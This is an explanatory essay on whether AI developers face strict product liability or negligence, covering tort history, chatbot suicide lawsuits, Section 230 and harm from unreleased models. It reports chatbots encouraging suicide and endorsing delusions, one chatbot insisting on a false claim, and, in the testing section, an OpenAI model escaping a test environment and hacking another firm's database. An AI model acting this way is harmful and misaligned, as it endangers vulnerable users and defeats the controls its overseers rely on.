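# Strict product liability for releasing AI models to the public

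## What does strict liability mean, and how does it differ from negligence?

Strict product liability is a rule of tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. Under this rule, a business that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the business took every reasonable precaution. American courts developed the rule in the mid-twentieth century for goods such as bottled drinks, power tools and cars. Some legal scholars now want to apply it, or an even stricter rule, to artificial intelligence (AI). A developer, the company that trains an AI model and decides whether and how to release it, would then owe damages for harm caused by a defective model, even without proof that it had been careless.

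Current law is less demanding than strict liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) says that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, wants negligence to remain the main rule. No state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that judges make most tort law by deciding cases and that legislatures can change it by statute. Each state has its own tort law, so whether software counts as a product may differ between states.

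### What a negligence claim must prove

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury.

Duty is usually easy to establish when someone suffers physical harm or property damage, because everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent, who would probably have no negligence claim under existing doctrine, however careless the developer had been.

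Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. California judges tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Expert opinion and earlier cases help define that standard, and a defendant that broke a safety statute or ignored its industry's usual precautions has a weak case. In a case against an AI developer, the parties would argue over issues such as how thoroughly it tested the model and what safeguards it installed.

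The plaintiff must then connect the carelessness to the injury. *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, requires that the defendant's negligence be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Courts generally refuse to hold a defendant liable for injuries it could not have foreseen, and a third party's unforeseeable crime can relieve the defendant of liability. AI makes the connection harder to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login was stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved.

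### What strict liability takes away

Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove breach, that is, that the defendant was careless. Nor can the defendant avoid liability by showing that it took care. The plaintiff must still prove an injury and trace it to the defendant.

Two forms of strict liability matter for AI. Under product liability, the plaintiff must prove a defect, meaning a flaw in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. The other form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. The plaintiff need not prove a defect in these cases, so a blasting company can be liable even if its dynamite worked exactly as the maker intended. Courts decide which activities qualify by weighing factors such as the size of the risk and how far care can reduce it. They seldom add new activities, and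 they typically decline to apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control.

| The plaintiff must prove | Negligence | Defective product | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A causal link | From the careless act | From the defect | From the activity |
| Carelessness | Yes | No | No |
| A defect | No | Yes | No |

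The "No" for carelessness in the product column needs a qualification, which comes out of the history of the rule.

### From a broken bottle to a general rule

Strict product liability in America owes much to one judge's opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which he agreed with the Supreme Court of California's result but rejected his colleagues' reasoning. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola from a case into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and left a deep five-inch cut. A restaurant employee threw away the pieces. At trial, Escola's lawyers conceded that they could not point to any specific careless act by the bottling company.

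They relied instead on *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence when the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury and such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence. The majority accepted the argument, reasoning that either the bottle held too much gas or its glass was flawed. Overfilling suggested carelessness, since only the bottling company filled the bottles. An engineer from the bottle manufacturer testified that it tested about one in every 600 new bottles at 450 pounds per square inch, against a normal pressure below 50, and that its tests were "pretty near" infallible. The bottling company refilled used bottles without repeating these tests. If flaws developed with use, the court reasoned, the company should have run suitable tests or stopped reusing bottles. The company had offered evidence of its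 precautions, but the court let the jury decide whether they were enough. The jury had awarded Escola $2,900. Her workers' compensation claim had brought her $42.60, according to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, a history of the case.

Justice Roger Traynor thought the company should pay whether or not it had been negligent. He argued that responsibility should fall where it would most reduce the danger, and that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring, while the public cannot. Making manufacturers pay would also discourage them from marketing defective goods. The cost of an injury could overwhelm the victim, but the manufacturer could insure against it and spread it across all its customers.

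Traynor was also concerned about how hard negligence is to prove. An injured customer does not know the manufacturing process, and so can hardly identify what went wrong or rebut the company's account of its own care. Juries could already infer negligence from the accident and hold to that inference despite strong evidence of care. He thought this was close to strict liability, and he wanted courts to impose strict liability openly.

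In his view, the law was already close to strict liability for manufacturers. California's food statutes punished sellers of adulterated food without proof of fault, and he saw no reason to treat other dangerous goods differently. Retailers were already liable to their customers for unsafe products under an implied warranty, a promise about quality that the law treats as part of a sale. A retailer that paid could recover the money from its supplier, so the manufacturer bore the loss in the end, after a string of wasteful lawsuits. He thought it would be simpler to let the injured person sue the manufacturer directly.

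Finally, with mass production, customers could no longer inspect what they bought, manufacturing methods were often secret, and companies used advertising and trademarks to persuade people to trust products. Traynor would hold the manufacturer responsible only for a product's safety in "normal and proper use", and only for injuries traceable to its condition when it reached the market. Both limits fit AI poorly, because much of the worry is about deliberate misuse and models that other people have altered.

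No other judge joined his opinion. Nineteen years later, he wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of California in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman was turning wood on a combination power tool, a gift from his wife, when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. His experts blamed weak set screws, which let normal vibration loosen the machine's grip. A jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer objected that he had waited ten and a half months to give notice of a breach of warranty.

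Traynor answered that the notice rule suited merchants dealing with one another but became a trap for injured consumers. More importantly, Greenman did not need a warranty. The court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it markets a product knowing that people will use it without checking for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of such injuries, since the victims could not protect themselves. Greenman's evidence would also have supported a finding of negligence, so he could have won without the new rule.

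The rule then spread through a Restatement, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of scholars, lawyers and judges. Restatements set out the law as it stands or, as the American Law Institute (2025) puts it, as a court might appropriately state it. They are not law, as Open Casebook notes, but judges find them persuasive and sometimes adopt their rules. Section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, which the institute approved in 1964, made anyone in the business of selling a product liable for physical harm if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. It applied even to a seller that had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the victim, as long as the product reached the user without substantial change. The great majority of states adopted it, according to the CALI casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective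 Condition*.

By the 1990s courts disagreed about what "defective" meant, so the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* replaced section 402A with separate standards for manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Only the first standard is fully strict. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. For a design or warning defect, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design, or reasonable instructions or warnings, would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Juries consider similar questions in negligence cases, which is why van der Merwe and colleagues call product liability a mix of strict standards and standards closer to negligence, and say the mix varies by state.

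### The same bottle under each rule

Suppose a bottler is more careful than the one in *Escola* and tests every bottle, new or used, by the best available method. One bottle has a hairline crack that no existing test can detect, and it explodes in a waitress's hand.

Her negligence claim probably fails. The bottler owed her a duty, and its bottle injured her, but a reasonably careful company would have done nothing differently. She may be able to argue that the explosion itself is evidence of negligence, but the bottler can answer with its test records, and she has no evidence to counter them. California's jury instruction for negligence in product cases, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), still requires her to prove that the bottler was negligent in making, inspecting or supplying the bottle.

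She wins under strict liability. Under the council's instruction 1201, on manufacturing defects, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made or sold the product, that the product had the defect when it left the defendant's possession, that she was harmed, and that the defect was a substantial factor in that harm. Her case meets all four requirements, and the test records are irrelevant to them.

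If a colleague had cracked a sound bottle by dropping the case, the plaintiff would lose under either rule, because the bottle was not defective when it left the bottler. If the company had chosen thin glass for every bottle in the line, her claim would concern design. She would need to show that thicker glass was a reasonable alternative, and the two rules would differ less. A dangerous AI model will often be more like the thin glass than the hidden crack. Ramakrishnan doubts that even egregious flaws in a model's behaviour count as manufacturing defects.

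Under either rule, a winning plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. The $2,900 awarded in Escola was compensatory. A court can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. Section 908 of the Second Restatement allows these only for outrageous conduct, arising from an evil motive or from reckless indifference to other people's rights. Fault therefore still matters under strict liability, and a plaintiff who wants punitive damages has reason to look for internal documents showing that the developer knew of a danger and ignored it.

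### How developers train, test and release models

The models at issue are general-purpose systems that can hold conversations, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Ramakrishnan describes how companies make them. A model is a mathematical function containing a vast number of numerical values, called weights, which start out more or less random. In the first stage of training, a computer feeds the model some text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Repeating this over much of the text on the internet makes the model good at continuing text and little else.

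Further training makes the model useful. The developer may show it examples of good answers, or have it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The same methods can teach it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons. Programmers write the instructions in conventional software, but nobody chooses a model's individual weights or can tell from them how the model will behave.

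Developers therefore test models by observing what they do. They check for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and for harmful tendencies, such as encouraging a suicidal user. Testing before release will miss some things, because a little extra training or added software can make a model much more capable at a task, and people sometimes discover the most effective techniques only after release.

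Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the developer. With closed access, outsiders use the model through an app or a paid interface while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. Customers include deployers, which are businesses that build another company's model into their own services. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, correct faults and cut users off, though determined users still get around the safeguards.

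Anyone can download, copy and alter a model with open weights. A person with modest technical skill can train the safeguards away, and the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model's inner workings, which they generally can't do through a paid interface.

Staged access lies between the two. The developer starts with selected users and adds more later, or gives different groups different levels of access. In 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of a language model first and held back the larger ones for fear of misuse. In 2026 Anthropic gave a model with unusual hacking ability to selected organisations, including some that look after critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly.

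Developers use their newest models internally, without releasing them, to speed up their own research and to test and monitor other models. This use can still harm outsiders. For example, in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database.

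## Is an AI model a product, and when is it defective?

A person injured by an AI model can bring a strict product liability claim only if the court accepts that the model, or the app built around it, is a product. If the court calls it a service, the plaintiff will usually have to prove negligence. The classification also affects whom the plaintiff can sue, because product liability covers every business in the chain of distribution, including sellers that had no part in the design.

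Product liability law developed around physical goods. Section 402A of the Second Restatement doesn't define "product", but its examples include a car, a water heater and a chair. Under the Third Restatement, a product is tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count as products if people distribute and use them in much the same way, but services do not. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the Restatement's reporters noted that many commentators wanted software to count as a product.

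AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers and charges for access resembles a service provider. Its customers mostly receive words, and American courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products. Ramakrishnan cites a 1991 case about an encyclopedia with dangerously wrong information about mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable under product liability or negligence, partly because of the First Amendment. If a chatbot gives the same wrong information, a court has to decide whether to treat it like the book.

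### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first major American ruling on chatbots in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI characters modelled on celebrities, fictional people or professionals such as therapists. Judge Anne Conway took the facts from the plaintiff's complaint.

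Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023, which the company then rated as suitable for children 12 and over. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit the basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing that he used the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone, told the character that he could come home to her right away, and received a reply urging him to do so. He took his own life moments later.

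His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued mainly that Character.AI was not a product and that the First Amendment barred every claim.

On the first argument, Conway separated Garcia's allegations about what the characters had said about sex and suicide from those about how the company had built the app. Garcia alleged that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters to seem human, with stutters and a "typing" indicator. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that even if the conversations did the harm, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

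The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert that right on its users' behalf, but she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the chatbots to video-game characters and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made them alike. In her view, speech has to express something. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court, who wondered whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

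Conway also let the claims against Google go ahead. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google, and that Google helped integrate its technology into the app and supplied the computing power. If so, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any developer that supplies a model to a deployer strictly liable for harm from the deployer's service.

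Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she decided only that Garcia could continue. The American free-speech organisation FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The company settled in January 2026, before trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

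Goldman thinks she was wrong on both points. He would confine product liability to physical goods. He also argues that an app's defects can't be separated from its ideas, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does, and because design choices are themselves expression. He considers it beyond dispute that words strung together are speech, and thinks the real question is who the speaker is. FIRE argues that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

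Conway's distinction is easier to apply to some of Garcia's complaints than to others. A lawyer can describe a missing age check without quoting any of the chatbot's messages. A character's stutter is harder to classify because it is both a feature the company built and part of the text of those messages.

### How other courts have classified software

Conway took her distinction from earlier cases about apps. In Florida in 2022, a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app and not the information it displayed. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals also held that a ride-hailing app is a product. An appeals court's decision carries more weight than a trial judge's, but only Missouri courts have to follow this one.

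Two California judges disagreed in 2023 about whether product liability law covers social media platforms. In October, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) that the platforms are not products, but she let the users' negligence claims proceed. In the parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers looked at particular features of the platforms and held that some were enough like physical goods to support a product liability claim.

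In March 2026 a jury in the state litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The plaintiffs won even though the court had declined to extend product liability to the platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which urges California to extend it.

Much of the current litigation concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI by June 2026. Florida had just become the first state to sue, calling ChatGPT a dangerous product. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard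 and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight more state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints in a single week in October 2026.

In February 2026, a California judge brought twelve suits together under the title San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The title is only a name for the proceeding, and the order dealt with whether to coordinate the cases, so neither settles whether ChatGPT is a product.

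The other order came in April, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. The federal suit claims that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had first killed his mother. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause the suit because a case about the mother's death was already under way in state court. The judge refused, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyers, Hagens Berman, list this as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but the judge was deciding whether to wait for the state court and did not rule that ChatGPT is a product.

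A court in China has ruled on whether generative AI is a product. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. It then insisted that it was right and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong. The user sued the developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. Accounts of the case agree that the court held that generative AI is not a product for the purposes of strict liability, so the user had to prove fault. The court also warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. The lawyer Ivy Liang dates the decision to January 2026 and reports that neither side appealed, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) states that the court published the case on 29 December 2025.

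The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. Sixth Tone, a news site based in Shanghai, describes it as covering hallucinations, false information that a model presents as fact. The user could not prove any loss, and a court might reason differently if someone had died.

Legislatures could settle the matter by declaring AI a product, and a bill in the US Senate would do that. Until they do, American cases point towards treating specific features of an app as products, with California's state courts the main exception so far. Plaintiffs therefore have a better chance if they complain about a feature rather than a sentence the app produced.

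### Section 230

Developers may have another defence in Section 230, a federal statute from 1996 that protects internet companies from liability for publishing what other people write. If one user libels another on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network.

In the California social media litigation, the judge explained in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) that the negligence claim survived because several of its theories did not depend on treating the companies as publishers of their users' posts. Other allegations could be read as depending on that treatment, and those remained open to challenge.

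Chatbots make the defence harder to use, because the model composes the text itself. Developers might answer that a model works more like a search engine, assembling its replies from material other people wrote. The law firm Houston Harbaugh sets out both positions and regards the question as unresolved. The developers' argument seems weak when a chatbot character tells a boy it loves him, since no third party wrote that message. It is stronger when a chatbot closely summarises a web page someone else wrote.

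A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 can still lose. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* advises defendants to contest duty, injury and causation instead. It cites a gambling case, *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive design because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Many users who say a chatbot harmed them describe distress, dependence or delusions, and they would have trouble meeting that requirement.

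### What counts as a defect

If the court accepts that a model or app is a product, the plaintiff still has to prove a defect in its manufacture, warnings or design.

Manufacturing defects are likely to be rare. Copies of software are normally identical, so a dangerous tendency in a model will affect every user's copy. A manufacturing defect might be a corrupted set of weights on one server. A plaintiff could argue that a model has a manufacturing defect whenever it behaves in a way its developer did not intend, but a court would struggle to say what the model had departed from, because the developer never drew up a blueprint of the weights.

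A warning claim concerns what the developer told people about the risks. Garcia said that if she had known of the app's dangers, she would have kept her son off it. The defendants objected that she had not alleged any habit of reading warnings or using parental controls, but Conway held that she did not need to at that stage. The point could have mattered at trial, because under Florida law a plaintiff who ignored a warning, or already knew of the danger, cannot blame the injury on a missing warning. Some courts help plaintiffs by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning, which is called a "heeding presumption".

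Most serious claims against developers will concern design. Courts use two main tests, and California recognises both.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test is easy to apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide, because ordinary consumers don't expect that. It is much harder to apply when a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong, because it is hard to say how often ordinary consumers expect such errors.

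The test also works badly for people who never used the product. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which someone turned fertiliser into a bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed a victim's claim against the manufacturer because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A cyberattack victim's claim could fail for the same reason, because the model would have done what its user wanted. European law arguably handles this better. Under the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", and that person does not have to be the buyer.

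Under the risk-utility test, jurors compare a design's dangers with its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. The word "strict" is misleading here because a company taking reasonable care would make the same comparison before selling the product. A jury that finds the design unreasonable has therefore come close to finding the company negligent. In a 1998 case about a Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that if the car's design was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it.

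Some differences remain. The plaintiff does not have to show that any particular engineer or manager behaved badly. A retailer can be liable for a design it had no part in. In California, once the plaintiff has linked the design to the injury, the defendant has to justify the design.

### A chatbot and a suicidal user

Suppose a developer offers a companion chatbot in California. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, tells it to agree with users and keep them talking. A 20-year-old with a history of depression uses the chatbot for several weeks. He tells it that he wants to die, and it replies that his reasons make sense. He dies by suicide, and his parents sue.

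Families have made comparable allegations in real cases. In one of the coordinated suits against OpenAI, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, claim that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

The parents in the example first have to persuade the judge that the chatbot is a product. Under California's jury instruction on risk and utility, they then have to prove that the developer made, distributed or sold the chatbot, that they suffered harm, and that the chatbot's design was a substantial factor in causing it. The first of these is easy to prove here because the developer offered the chatbot to the public. A claim about a model that never left the company can fail on this point.

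Once the parents have proved those three things, the jury must find for them unless the developer proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The parents do not have to prove that the developer was careless or that a safer design existed. Under the Third Restatement, they would have to show a reasonable alternative design. The difference matters most when the evidence on risks and benefits is evenly balanced, because the parents would then win in California but lose in a state that follows the Third Restatement.

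The instruction lists five factors for the jury. The evidence in this table is hypothetical.

| Factor | The parents' evidence | The developer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the potential harm | The death | Little it could usefully dispute |
| Likelihood of the harm | Earlier complaints and logs of similar conversations | The number of conversations that ended without harm |
| Feasibility of a safer design at the time | Competing chatbots that referred users in crisis to a helpline | Tests in which the available filters missed indirect statements |
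| Cost of the safer design | An engineer's estimate that a new system prompt would cost almost nothing | The cost of building and running a reliable filter |
| Disadvantages of the safer design | Few, if the chatbot steps in only when a user is clearly in danger | False alarms that cut off novelists and people who are grieving |

Much depends on how the lawyers define "the design". The developer would want jurors to consider the whole chatbot, which may comfort many lonely people, while the parents would focus on the instruction telling the model to agree with users. The parents' definition fits the last three factors better, because each involves comparing the chatbot with a safer version of itself. The developer would then have to show what the public gained from a chatbot that agreed even with suicidal users.

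Jurors also have to consider which designs were feasible "at the time of manufacture". That phrase suits a power tool, but a developer may change a chatbot many times in a year, so its date of manufacture can be unclear. The sensible choice is probably the date of the version the young man was using, but the parties could dispute it, especially if the chatbot changed during those weeks.

Causation may be the hardest part. The young man was depressed before he opened the app, and the developer will argue that his illness caused his death. OpenAI's formal answer to the Raine family's suit alleged that their son had a pre-existing mental illness. But the parents only have to prove that the chatbot was a substantial factor, not that it was the only cause.

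The parents would have better records than most plaintiffs. The logs would show what their son said, how the replies changed over time and how soon he died after the last one. Doctors who treated him could describe his condition before and after he began using the chatbot. An expert could also feed his messages to a version with a better system prompt, so the jury could compare the replies. The comparison would not be conclusive, since a model can answer the same message differently each time and he might have responded differently to a kinder reply.

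If the parents sue for negligence because the developer tested too little, they must also show that more testing would have prevented the death. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that this may be difficult because the models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rules of proof in such cases. In 1962 a federal appeals court made a shipowner pay in full after a captain declined to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard, even though the man had last been seen more than five hours earlier and a search might well have failed. In 1998 another appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

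These decisions depended on evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability, judges would still weigh carelessness without admitting it, or would perhaps dismiss more claims for lack of proof of causation. If he is right, parents who sue under strict liability would still want the developer's internal test results.

The link is even weaker when the user harms somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

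### Testing and the malfunction rule

The companion chatbot case fits product law well, because the parents can point to a line in the system prompt and propose a better one. Many failures can't be traced to such a line, because training can leave a model with a dangerous tendency that nobody chose. The fault may then lie in the company's procedures, because it tested the model too little to find the problem before release.

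Ramakrishnan objects to the product label mainly because it draws jurors' attention to the finished model and away from the company's procedures. Asking a jury about the cost of "an alternative design" is at best an indirect way of asking how much testing the company should have done. In other cases the model has no flaw, and the mistake is the company's. Employees monitoring the model's use may fail to notice that a customer is planning an attack with it, or the company may give a powerful model to a customer who plainly cannot be trusted with it.

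A design defect claim usually needs a safer alternative design, which is hardest to show for a useful model that nobody knows how to make safe. Courts rarely call a product defective without such an alternative unless the product has very little social value. The design claim may therefore fail even if a reasonable company would have decided not to release the model. A negligence claim, however, can target the decision to release it.

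Plaintiffs can often reduce the difficulty by bringing both claims together, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this removes it. The jury hears the same evidence and the same story for both claims. As the Blazer case shows, courts may not let the jury find a company negligent in designing a product that was not defective.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is probably the best-known advocate of applying product liability to AI. Much of her work concerns medical devices that use AI. According to UIC Law Library, she argues that AI systems resemble other products because companies design, sell and market them with particular functions and promises. The library says she also proposes borrowing from the regulation of medical devices that change after sale, by combining safety standards before approval with monitoring and liability afterwards.

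Sharkey also answers the objection about procedures, arguing that a plaintiff could cite a developer's choices about how to clean the training data or test the model as evidence in a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework can distort the significance of those choices. Both points seem right. In the companion chatbot case, the developer's test results would help show how likely the harm was and whether a safer version was feasible. Sharkey's answer helps less when employees misjudge a customer, because there is no better model to compare with the one the company released.

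Ramakrishnan would instead bring one of product liability's advantages into negligence law. Under product liability's malfunction doctrine, a jury can infer a defect from the way a product failed, even if nobody can identify the flaw. He proposes a similar rule for cases where an AI model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect. The plaintiff could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

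This resembles the inference the court allowed in *Escola*, and it would help the parents in the example. A person who encouraged a depressed 20-year-old to kill himself might well have committed a crime, so the parents could get to a jury with the conversation alone, without an expert to explain the model's weights or a former employee to describe its testing. The rule would also cover models that a company never released, because negligence does not require a sale.

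The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had tested the chatbot with thousands of simulated users in crisis, that the chatbot had responded safely every time, and that no known method would have revealed the fault. Jurors who believed this could find that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the parents would receive nothing. Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict liability that would compensate them anyway, but only for egregious chatbot behaviour, such as actively endorsing a user's clearly psychotic delusions.

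## Does it matter whether the harm comes from internal testing or from public release?

It matters a great deal under product liability and much less under negligence. Section 1 of the Third Restatement makes businesses "selling or otherwise distributing products" liable only for defective products that they sold or distributed. If a cracked bottle explodes on the bottler's loading dock and cuts a passer-by, she has no product liability claim, because the bottle never went on the market. She can still sue for negligence, since the duty to take reasonable care doesn't depend on a sale.

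An AI model can harm people outside the company before it is released, which rarely happens with a product like a bottle. A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it, and in the meantime the model can act on the internet or be obtained by people who would misuse it. Ramakrishnan considers five such situations and concludes that product liability would not cover four of them, even if every court agreed that models are products. In the fifth, open weights, whether it applies depends on why the developer gave the model away.

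### Stolen and intercepted weights

Suppose an employee steals the weights of a badly guarded model and uses them to kill people. Product liability does not apply, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything, but negligence law does, even though the immediate cause was a crime. Courts sometimes excuse defendants from liability for other people's crimes, but Ramakrishnan finds that they often refuse to when the criminal took something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was both severe and highly foreseeable. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court of Florida held that an organisation that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing with it. A plaintiff would compare the weights to the anthrax, and the strength of that comparison would presumably depend on what the developer's own tests had shown the model could do.

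A developer might also lose a model's weights to a foreign adversary by taking too few precautions while delivering the model to a government agency for classified safety testing. The victims would again need to prove negligence, because handing over a model for testing is not a commercial distribution. In the known example of a physical transfer, which was not for testing, OpenAI staff, with armed security, carried a model's weights into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

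A sale would not have helped the victims much in either situation, because a plaintiff in a product case has to show a defect in the model, and the fault lay in the lock or the courier.

### Open weights

A teenager downloads a free model, and its responses persuade him to hurt himself because the developer never tested it for that tendency. The fact that the developer charged nothing does not by itself rule out strict liability. Section 20(b) of the Third Restatement counts a business as a distributor if it gives products away to promote their use or "some other commercial activity", as a shampoo company does when it hands out free samples.

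Ramakrishnan applies this to "commoditizing the complement", in which a company gives away one thing so that people will buy more of another. A company that rents out computing power might release a model for free because its customers will pay to run it. He thinks a court could arguably treat that as commercial distribution. A company that gave away a small model to advertise a larger, paid one would be even closer to the shampoo company. If the developer had no such motive, he thinks the release is almost certainly not a commercial distribution. A university group's release of weights for other researchers would probably not count as commercial distribution.

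Many releases will fall between these. A company might publish weights to impress engineers it hopes to hire, or to weaken a competitor. The parties would then argue about motive, and the plaintiff would want the developer's emails and its statements to investors. It seems odd for the teenager's claim to depend on motive, because the same weights could injure him in the same way whatever the developer hoped to gain. In a negligence case, motive matters much less, and the main issue would be the missing tests, unless the court made a policy exception for open releases.

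Courts could extend product liability to free releases without a commercial motive. In 1970, the Supreme Court of California extended it from sellers to businesses that lease goods. But past extensions all involved commercial distributors, and Ramakrishnan warns about the side effects of going further. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a defective model, builds it into a small free app and puts the app online. If the developer's non-commercial release counts as distribution, the hobbyist's probably does too, which would make him strictly liable for a flaw he didn't create and may be unable to fix. A court could make an exception for him, but Ramakrishnan replies that the law becomes less predictable as courts need more exceptions.

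### Private access and internal use

A developer may decide that a model is too dangerous to release and give a copy only to a trusted outside firm to test its capabilities. If a criminal on the firm's staff steals the copy and misuses it, in Ramakrishnan's view the developer faces no product liability, because it has not sold or commercially distributed the model. The developer may still have been negligent if a proper check of the firm would have exposed the problem.

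Internal use shows the difference most clearly. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that doesn't release a model but uses it on message boards to persuade people to subscribe to the company's other chatbots. The model agrees with one man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The brother can't bring a product liability claim because the developer never sold the model. He can still sue for negligence, because a developer that lets a model talk to strangers can foresee this sort of harm.

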